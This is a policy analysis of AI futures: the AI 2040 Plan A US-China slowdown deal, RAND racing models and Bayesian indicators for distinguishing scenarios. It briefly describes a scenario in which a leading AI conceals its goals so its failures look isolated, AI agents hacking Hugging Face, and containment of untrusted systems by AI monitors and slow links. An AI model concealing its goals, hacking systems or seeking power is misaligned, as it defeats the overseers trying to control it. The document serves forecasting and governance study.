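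Narayanan and Kapoor consider inequality and concentrated power more important risks than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. They therefore favour competition, including open-weight models, and oppose licences that would concentrate development by restricting who may build powerful AI. They add that when many applications depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They acknowledge that wider access could make a superintelligence harder to control. People who expect superintelligence soon may want licences to concentrate development, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than hundreds.

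## Scenarios in which rivals cooperate

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China, known as Plan A. The deal relies on tracking the chips that all frontier companies need, so governments could watch dozens of companies at once. RAND's Corked Bottle, CFG's Diplomacy and the British Augmented Growth also include agreements, but Plan A has much more detail on how two governments that distrust each other could check compliance.

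### The deal in *AI 2040*

In the scenario, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030 if nobody had intervened. The American president proposes a deal, and China accepts because it fears unemployment, unrest and rogue AI. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an enforced tie would also favour China because it is losing the race.

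*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements, describes the first year's checks. Chip factories and the owners of large data centres declare their sales and purchases. The declarations start with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia AI chip. Within a year, they cover every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world total. Analysts cannot trace about 1 per cent of the chips sold. Satellite images reveal half of those chips, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

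Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies keep running their existing models, and each country installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training a new one. These devices are not ready to deploy. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's survey from December, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Governments would find this much harder to accept.

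Computing power is the natural thing to check because frontier AI requires it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains. Checking computing power is less suited to small devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers many agreements workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. A government could therefore comply with a limit on training and still put AI in its drones.

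Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. The first is to slow down unless there is high confidence that the next step is safe. The second is to publish almost all AI research, while keeping customers' use of AI private. Rivals and outside auditors can then see how developers train each model, which makes secret loyalties hard to hide. The third is to spread AI widely. Slower progress and open research let dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. The fourth is to keep progress reversible. A government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm, so regulators steer developers towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms.

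By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries pause again. Because they don't yet trust these systems, they keep them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI from other companies and countries monitors them. The systems work mainly on alignment research. In 2040, once regulators are satisfied with the results, a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

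### Why the plan includes a way to destroy data centres

The longer a pause lasts, the more dangerous its collapse would be, because companies keep building data centres. In the scenario, the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents in the first year of the deal and 60 billion in 2034, more than 200 times as many. If the deal failed in 2034, both countries could race much faster than they could have in 2029.

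Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China and the United States would each build their new data centres where the other could reach them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, says on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that the aim is to return both sides to roughly where they were before the deal.

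That would work for hardware but not for knowledge, since both countries would keep every algorithm published in the meantime. It would also make a false alarm very damaging.

Plan A expects the deal to weaken with time. Alexander points to two precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan therefore tries to finish its work in about a decade.

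### When racing pays

Whether two governments would keep such a deal depends on what each could gain by breaking it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and racing, which is faster but neglects risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country races, the careful one finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either races, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

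The table uses invented figures of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Two careful countries have equal chances of finishing first, so each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If only one country races, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 and its careful rival expects 4, each minus the shared cost. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Cost 1, rival careful | Cost 1, rival races | Cost 3, rival careful | Cost 3, rival races |
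|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Race | 7, 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

When the shared cost c is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 7 rather than 6 if the rival is careful, and 5 rather than 3 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. In general, racing dominates when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side is what a country gains from a better chance of finishing first, which here is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

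When the shared cost, c, is 3, a country does best to match its rival. Being careful yields 6 rather than 5 against a careful rival, and racing yields 3 rather than 1 against a racing one. Each country's choice now depends on q, the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. Compared with being careful, racing gains a country 2 if its rival races and 2 − c if its rival is careful, so being careful is better when q × c is greater than 2. A country must be more than 67 per cent sure that its rival will be careful if the cost is 3, but only more than 40 per cent sure if it is 5. A higher shared cost and better verification can therefore substitute for each other.

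Confidence in a rival's care is not enough when the cost is 1, because a country then gets 7 from racing against a careful rival and only 6 from being careful too. Verification can still help if it gives the rival time to respond. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other country to race too. The cheat expects 5d + 7(1 − d) = 7 − 2d, which is less than 6 once d is above 50 per cent. The argument for putting data centres within a rival's reach is that a cheat who is caught can then lose them as well. If that leaves the cheat with 3 instead of 5, a detection rate above 25 per cent is enough.

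Under the model's assumptions, one racing country creates as much danger as two, so caution is never the best response to a racing rival, however great the shared harm. If a second racing country added to the danger, a sufficiently frightened government might hold back even if its rival did not.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Countries can then stay careful because each threatens to race permanently if the other cheats. The threat is strongest when AGI is likely to be far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, countries have less future cooperation to lose, so the threat weakens. A deal would therefore be easiest to keep when AGI seemed distant, though governments might see the least need for one then.

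*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a second RAND model, in which the United States and China would both do best economically by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Unlike in the first model, repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do decisive new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. In both models, a large enough shared danger can change the incentives.

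### What the authors recommend and what they expect

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) introduced the letters to rank plans by the political will they require. *AI 2040* adds Plan S, an indefinite halt. In a supplement, Eli Lifland estimated what would follow if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. Five of the authors separately estimated how likely each plan is to happen. The table gives both sets of figures as Hamamoto reports them.

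| Plan | Years from automated coding to AI that could seize power | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
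| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at almost full speed | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The authors recommend Plan A but consider Plan D the most likely. Lifland's figure for a great future implies only about a 1 to 6 per cent chance that governments adopt Plan A and it turns out very well. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from Kokotajlo's 10 per cent to Ryan Greenblatt's 55 per cent.

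They are sympathetic to Plan S, which is simpler than Plan A and might be better, but they prefer Plan A because they think a halt would probably collapse within a decade or so. By then, alignment researchers would have made less progress because they would have had no stronger AI to study or to help them.

Kokotajlo's own forecast is a problem for the plan, because his median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins. He said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that he does not expect people to solve the problems in time, and he put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating American companies first and seeking an international agreement afterwards. It argues that regulating American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers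 learn from American models.

### Two pathways without a grand bargain

The non-profit Foresight Institute published *AI Pathways*, two scenarios that do not depend on a deal between Washington and Beijing. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts and revised the drafts in response to comments. They present both scenarios as plausible under certain conditions and recommend neither.

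In the Tool AI Pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. Such tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In the RAND model, this makes A − B smaller, because a country with excellent tools loses less if its rival builds AGI first. Many companies could supply the tools, so no central project would have to control them.

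The Tool AI pathway depends on something stopping developers from giving the tools more autonomy, even though customers will pay for it. The leading systems already work as agents, so companies would have to restrict products they sell. Support for the pathway may also be temporary. Nearly every expert interviewed preferred it, at least for the near term, but a reader reported that only one of 39 people in his own survey voted to ban AI agents. The project replied that people see Tool AI mostly as an interim stage, which leaves them free to develop AGI later.

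In the d/acc Pathway, named for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, communities and companies build technology that makes attacks and failures less harmful. For example, a town's solar panels and batteries earn money from the national grid in normal times and keep the power on when the grid fails. Local farms supplement the large food producers. If more places can withstand an attack, a country has less need to win an AI race to keep itself safe, and no central authority has to prevent every attack.

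The protection would be unequal, because rich communities could afford several days of backup power and poor ones could not. It would also work better against some dangers than others. Local batteries would help a town through a cyberattack on the grid but would not stop an AI system that had escaped control. Neither pathway prevents a determined government from racing to AGI.

### Objections to a negotiated slowdown

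Chip smuggling suggests cheating would be common. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. But those smugglers evaded controls that only one country imposed, while under Plan A both governments would inspect factories and data centres.

Plan A also tolerates some cheating. By the scenario's figures, a hidden 1 per cent of the world's computing power would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what Epoch AI estimated had been smuggled. Alexander reports that the team calculated a country hiding 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan relies heavily on this calculation, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's members had different intuitions about covert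 projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Enforcement could itself concentrate power. The policy commentator Séb Krier, whose critique Hamamoto summarises, warned about expanding the state in the name of transparency. The authors replied that Plan A does not nationalise AI companies and would show the public how governments use the strong powers they already have over those companies. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules mainly cover specialised chips costing about $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop.

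These replies deal with surveillance of ordinary people better than with the power of the two leading governments. The United States and China set the limit on AI capability, and Alexander describes other countries as observers with little real say. The United States receives 35 per cent of computing power and robots, China 20 per cent and the rest of the world 45 per cent. In 2032 each American adult receives a dividend of $45,000, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. The authors call that gap a concession to political reality.

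It is also unclear how the two governments would settle a dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how to make computing power visible but contains no procedure for making decisions. A more favourable post, *Total research transparency would be nice*, presents open research as the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate. Shared evidence could narrow a disagreement about a risky training method, but if American and Chinese regulators still drew different conclusions from it, somebody would need the final say.

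Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States and China would agree to the deal. China would gain access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues leaves out this conflict because it treats the two countries as identical. Plan A replies, in effect, that the lead is worth little, since it predicts that the lead will be small and that people will lose control of superintelligence if the race continues. That would persuade an American president who shared this view of the danger, but not one who expected to win the race safely.

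Delay also has drawbacks. People would wait longer for new medicines and for any help advanced AI might give in preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Alexander accepts that a long enough delay would do more harm than good but thinks this would take decades. He also points out that Plan A is slow only by comparison with an uncontrolled takeoff. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. That figure comes from the team's model, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would change at different rates of progress. If AI were going to stall anyway, a pause would cost money and add little safety.

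A breakthrough in algorithms could defeat the deal even if inspectors found nearly every chip. If a covert project had 1 per cent of an open project's computing power (an invented figure), a method that made training 100 times more efficient would let it match what the open project could do before the discovery. Publishing research makes this worse, because the covert project learns of each discovery at the same time as everyone else. One participant in a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replied that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses seem rare. But that record comes mostly from human researchers, and Plan A has vast numbers of expert-level AI systems at work from the mid-2030s. Alexander concedes that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, a deal between governments that don't trust each other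 becomes impossible.

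## How an indicator tells two scenarios apart

All the scenarios start from the same present, so much of what happens in the next year or two will fit several of them. An observation helps tell two scenarios apart only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule determines how much the observation should change a person's mind.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

If fast change has a probability of 25 per cent and gradual change 75 per cent, the odds of fast to gradual change are 1:3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one scenario divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

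odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an indicator has a 0.8 probability of appearing under fast change and 0.4 under gradual change (all figures in this example are invented). Its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Seeing the indicator therefore doubles the odds of fast change from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises its probability from 25 to 40 per cent.

If the indicator does not appear by its date, that is also evidence. Its absence has a probability of 0.2 under fast change and 0.6 under gradual change, a ratio of one third, so the odds of fast change fall to 1:9 and its probability to 10 per cent. Here the absence is stronger evidence than the appearance, because it divides the odds by three while the appearance doubles them. People easily overlook things that don't happen, so each indicator needs a date after which its absence counts as evidence.

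An indicator that is equally likely under two scenarios does not help tell them apart, however striking it is. For example, in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two British scenarios in which progress slows, the value of AI companies falls in 2028 and a wider market correction follows. A crash that year would not help choose between these two, but it could still favour both of them over Augmented Growth, which has no crash.

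People can use the same likelihood ratio without agreeing on the starting odds. Someone who starts at 3:1 in favour of fast change would move to 6:1, or 86 per cent, on seeing the indicator. That person and the one now at 40 per cent still disagree, but the indicator has made both think fast change is more likely than they did before.

They do have to agree on the two likelihoods, which are usually guesses. The Government Office for Science tells users of its scenarios to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they were moving towards, but leaves the answer to them. Forecasters sometimes estimate probabilities within a scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. But such a catastrophe is no use as an early indicator,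 so whoever draws up a watch list will have to supply most of the likelihoods. Trying a range of values shows how much these guesses matter. If the 0.4 in the worked case could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability of fast change after seeing the indicator could range from 47 down to 31 per cent.

### Two indicators that move together

Suppose a second indicator appears, also with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying the odds by 2 again gives 4:3, so the probability of fast change is now 57 per cent. This calculation is correct only if the two indicators are independent within each scenario.

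Indicators often aren't independent. For example, a new model might set a record score on a coding test, then set another on a similar test a week later. Once the first record has happened, the second is very likely under either scenario. The ratio for the second indicator should therefore compare its probabilities given the first. If these are 0.95 under both scenarios, the second record adds no evidence and the probability stays at 40 per cent. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, it rises to 43 per cent. Neither case comes close to justifying a rise to 57 per cent.

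### Which scores separate the British scenarios

The published scores for the five British scenarios show where to look for indicators. The table uses these scores to compare the scenarios in pairs. If two scenarios have the same score on an uncertainty, a measure of that uncertainty is unlikely to tell them apart.

| Pair | Same score | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn and Open Frontier | Capability | Distribution, security, adoption and displacement (2 points each) |
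| Slow Burn and Augmented Growth | Distribution | Adoption (3) |
| Slow Burn and Transformation Economy | Security | Adoption (4) |
| Slow Burn and Take-Off | None | Capability and displacement (4 each) |
| Open Frontier and Augmented Growth | None | Security and cooperation (3 each) |
| Open Frontier and Transformation Economy | None | Distribution (4) |
| Open Frontier and Take-Off | None | Capability (4) |
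| Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy | Capability | Cooperation (4) |
| Augmented Growth and Take-Off | Adoption | Security and cooperation (4 each) |
| Transformation Economy and Take-Off | Cooperation | Security (3) |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe AI's capabilities in nearly identical terms, so even a perfect capability test could not tell them apart. An observer would have to look at who supplies the models, how far firms trust them and whether cyber defences hold. Employers give AI limited autonomy in Slow Burn but often give it a lot in Open Frontier. Cyber defence generally keeps up with attack in Slow Burn and falls behind in Open Frontier. A narrowing gap between open-weight and proprietary models is a poor indicator for this pair because it happens in both scenarios, although it goes further in Open Frontier.

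Labour displacement is the only uncertainty on which all five scenarios have different scores, so in principle it separates every pair. But it does so late, because the large workforce shifts in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin only in 2029. Capability does not separate the scenarios much sooner, because progress continues until 2028 even in the two slow ones.

The largest difference between two scenarios may be hidden from observers. Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ most on security, but in Take-Off the leading system conceals its goals, its failures look like isolated incidents and the fixes appear to work. An official watching security incidents might therefore mistake Take-Off for Transformation Economy. A better measure for this pair is how long the public waits for the leading models, since in Take-Off the US government and then its close allies get them months earlier.

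To get a likelihood ratio, rather than just a difference in scores, somebody has to choose an observable event and estimate its probability in each scenario. For Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the event might be that more than half of large firms run most of their AI work on open-weight models by the end of 2029. If its probability is 0.7 in Open Frontier and 0.2 in Slow Burn (invented figures), seeing it multiplies the odds of Open Frontier relative to Slow Burn by 3.5.

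### Probabilities for scenarios that overlap

Probabilities add up to 100 per cent only if the possibilities exclude one another and cover everything that could happen. The British scenarios do neither. The world in 2030 could have both Open Frontier's cheap Chinese models and Augmented Growth's stable employment. Someone could reasonably think it has a 60 per cent chance of resembling each scenario. These chances add up to 120 per cent because futures that resemble both are counted twice. Scaling them down to 50 per cent each would hide the overlap and leave no room for a future that resembles none of the five scenarios.

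The problem goes away if each indicator is tied to a single uncertainty instead of a whole scenario. Capability in 2030 could fall into one of three bands, based on the British report's three trajectories: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. If the bands have exact boundaries and no gaps between them, exactly one will be true at the end of 2030, so their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. A test result then changes the probabilities for capability, and a treaty changes those for cooperation. An observer still can't just multiply the probabilities for the two uncertainties, because capability and cooperation depend on each other.

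Another solution is to ask which scenario fits best. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports average answers of 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate.

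These answers add up to 100 per cent, but they are not the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, correctly objects that the institute's report presented them as probabilities. A panellist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid.

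### Five tests of a good indicator

A good indicator discriminates between scenarios, meaning that its likelihood ratio is far from one. It appears early enough to act on and is hard to game. The public can observe it, so a company or government cannot withhold the answer. Its definition, including the date and the pass mark, is fixed before the result is known, so nobody can reinterpret it to suit a favourite scenario.

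METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried out possible indicators of a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. Participants then answered again, supposing that AI had reached certain milestones.

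One milestone was that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. If that happened, the experts' median forecast was 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 18 per cent, so most of the disagreement disappeared. The superforecasters' change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts hardly changed their forecast, so the indicator is informative mainly to people who start out sceptical. METR calls the evidence only suggestive because the groups were so small.

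The table compares this indicator with a bad one, the score on MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The facts about MMLU come from Sarma and colleagues.

| Test | Month-long research projects | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | Yes, at least for sceptics | No; many leading models bunched in the high 80s after 2023, so another point fits any scenario |
| Early | Yes, if it precedes the acceleration | No longer; GPT-4 came close to human experts in 2023 |
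| Publicly observable | Only if developers let outsiders test their best models | Yes, for any released model |
| Hard to game | Yes, if the problems are new and unpublished | No; GPT-4 could guess missing answer options 57 per cent of the time, a sign that it may have seen the test in training |
| Defined in advance | Only if somebody fixes the projects, the judges and the pass mark | Yes |

MMLU does well on the two tests that are easiest to meet, while the research projects do well on the two that matter most. This trade-off is common. A multiple-choice score is easy to define and publish, but developers can train for it. Judging a month of original research takes experts and time, and the definition is more open to dispute.

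METR's participants also considered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that each take a person about a day. They judged that they would learn little from seeing AI beat people on it, because many of them already expected this to happen by 2027. They would have learned more from a failure. If success has a probability of 0.95 with an acceleration and 0.85 without one (invented figures), success barely changes the odds of an acceleration, but failure divides them by three.

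Even a good indicator may help settle only one question. METR and the institute also asked about four extreme social events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when the forecasters assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such effects, so a test of AI research ability would not change their forecasts for these events.

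### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when several hypotheses fit the same reports. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), published by the CIA, describes a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether the two are consistent. They look for "diagnostic" rows, where the marks differ between columns. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, check which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and list future events that would support or undermine it.

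If the table's columns were AI scenarios, it would quickly show when an event fits all of them. But unlike Bayes' rule, the method ignores how likely each hypothesis was at the start and counts only the evidence against it.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, received half a day's training in it. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. They also had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the man's language, and knew how common each was in every tribe.

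By Bayes' rule, the man was most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46 per cent, and least likely an Acanda, with 8 per cent. The evidence fits these two tribes about equally well, but there are six times as many Conda as Acanda. An analyst who ignores the size of the tribes can easily go wrong.

The training made almost no difference to accuracy. Thirty-six per cent of trained analysts chose the Conda, compared with 33 per cent of untrained analysts. Only 12 per cent of the trained group used the population shares, compared with 52 per cent of the untrained group. Trained analysts were also less consistent. Only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule in the same way to every piece of evidence, and only five followed the instruction to rely only on evidence against each hypothesis.

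Analysts trained in the method were much more likely to consider which evidence was diagnostic (80 against 32 per cent) and to check how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions (60 against 4 per cent). But they were not very good at choosing indicators. Of the 68 future indicators they listed, 27 could have either supported or undermined their conclusion, depending on the circumstances.

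Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that the trained analysts' probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Both papers report on the same experiment, so counting this result as a second failure of the method would repeat the mistake of treating correlated indicators as independent.

Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that does not help with such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible for weighing evidence. But the analysts already had a complete list of tribes, so the experiment could not show whether the method helps people think of all the possibilities. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns that people are poor at this. For AI scenarios, where the list is never complete, it may be worth keeping the table and replacing the counting rule with explicit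 likelihoods.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for good indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree starts with a person's probability for the final outcome. It then branches on whether some earlier event happens, and gives a new probability for that outcome on each branch.

The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction and named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10 per cent chance. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact conditions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds, spending about a minute on each question and then longer on the most promising ones.

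McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their belief. A question scores well only if the answer is in doubt and would matter. The indicator in the worked case shifts the probability of fast change by 15 points whether it appears or not. An event with a probability of 0.02 under fast change and 0.001 under gradual change has a likelihood ratio of 20, and seeing it would raise the probability of fast change from 25 to 87 per cent. But it almost never happens, so the average shift is less than one point.

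Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The top-ranked question was whether AI systems would, by 2030, shut many people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year. A popular question about language models playing chess ranked last, with a score of zero.

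Even the best questions resolved little uncertainty. The question about AI shutting people out resolved about 3.6 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, and the best question for any date resolved 6.3 per cent. The superforecasters initially put the probability of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average, and the experts put it at 17 per cent. If AI did shut people out, the average changes they gave would raise these probabilities to roughly 3 and 32 per cent, leaving the two groups still far apart.

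The exact written conditions can decide whether an event counts as a warning, and without them people could argue about it indefinitely. Another highly ranked question asked whether developers would have to try to disable or destroy an AI system costing over $5 million after it sought power by, for example, hacking. AI agents hacked Hugging Face's systems in 2026, but that alone would not satisfy the question.

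The method is expensive, and the rankings are fragile. Only four to six experts answered each question, so one extreme answer could dominate an average. As a check, the team included a question about AI making purchases on its own, picked at random from those that had done badly in the first round. The experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030. The rankings also record what people say would change their minds. Nobody will know whether it does, or should, until the events happen.

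Popular forecasting questions also tend to cover different topics from the interview questions. Nearly half of the topic labels on the website questions concerned faster AI progress, while 12 per cent concerned alignment and 7 per cent actual harm. On the interview questions, alignment and actual harm each made up 20 per cent of the labels. A government that chose its indicators from the popular questions would therefore learn more about how fast AI is progressing than about how safe it is.

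### Automatic triggers or continuing assessment

A government could decide in advance what it will do when an indicator appears. Frontier AI companies already do something similar in their safety frameworks, which require stronger precautions once a model shows certain dangerous capabilities. Deciding in advance makes it harder to explain the warning away or delay until it is too late to respond.

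Sarma and colleagues argue for using indicators to organise a continuing assessment, rather than as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They consider thresholds hard to specify in advance, expect people to dispute what they mean when they are reached, and think the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

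Governments did not respond when an examination was passed, partly because none had promised to, so the history does not show how a binding commitment would have worked. The worked case gives a better reason for caution about automatic responses. In it, 25 of 100 possible futures have fast change, and the indicator appears in 20 of them. It also appears in 30 of the 75 futures with gradual change. An automatic response would therefore be a false alarm in 30 of the 50 futures where the indicator appears, and would miss five of the 25 fast ones.

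Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of the response. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and prevents a loss only if change is fast. If the indicator appears, the probability of fast change is 40 per cent, so the precaution is worth taking if the loss would exceed £2.5 billion. If the indicator does not appear, the loss would have to exceed £10 billion. The indicator therefore changes the decision only for losses between these two figures. For a larger loss, the government should act without waiting for the indicator, and for a smaller one it should not act at all.

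Sarma and colleagues draw a related distinction between policy areas. They want security measures to respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses, provided the government has already built the programmes. Support for research should continue regardless of the indicators.

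They also recommend milder triggers, which require planners to reconsider their assumptions but do not dictate the response. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second is harder to use because companies are best placed to measure it and may be reluctant to share a figure that could bring regulation. If crossing 50 per cent had automatic legal consequences, companies would have a strong reason to underreport the figure.

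A trigger for review avoids committing a government to the wrong response, but the government can also use the review to put off any response. One remedy is to set a deadline for the review and a modest precaution, such as independent testing of the model concerned, that takes effect if the reviewers have not decided by then.

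## Indicators of how fast AI improves and spreads

Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about the arrival of AGI to three cruxes, disputed questions whose answers would change which scenario a person thinks likely. The capability crux is whether today's methods, given more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI-level systems would change the economy. The takeoff crux is how fast AI would keep improving once it matched people at key cognitive tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond.

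If takeoff is rapid and diffusion is slow, most of the progress happens inside AI companies and economic statistics barely move, so a low productivity figure is weak evidence against a takeoff. Sarma and colleagues list five indicators to watch, and the table gives their readings from early 2026.

| What to watch | Crux | Reading in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Capability | Expert level on some tests, well below it on the newest |
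| Spending on computing power | Capability | Frontier training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion |
| Automation of AI research | Takeoff | AI reportedly boosts programming and research, but people set the direction |
| Economic usefulness | Diffusion | Some workers are more productive, with no visible effect on national statistics |
| Capabilities that affect national security | None of the three | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

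Some of these readings soon went out of date. The last one, for example, is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

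Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, and that its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2:1 on a one-hour task and 4:1, an 80 per cent chance, on a half-hour task. This agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 30 minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could hand them over safely, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

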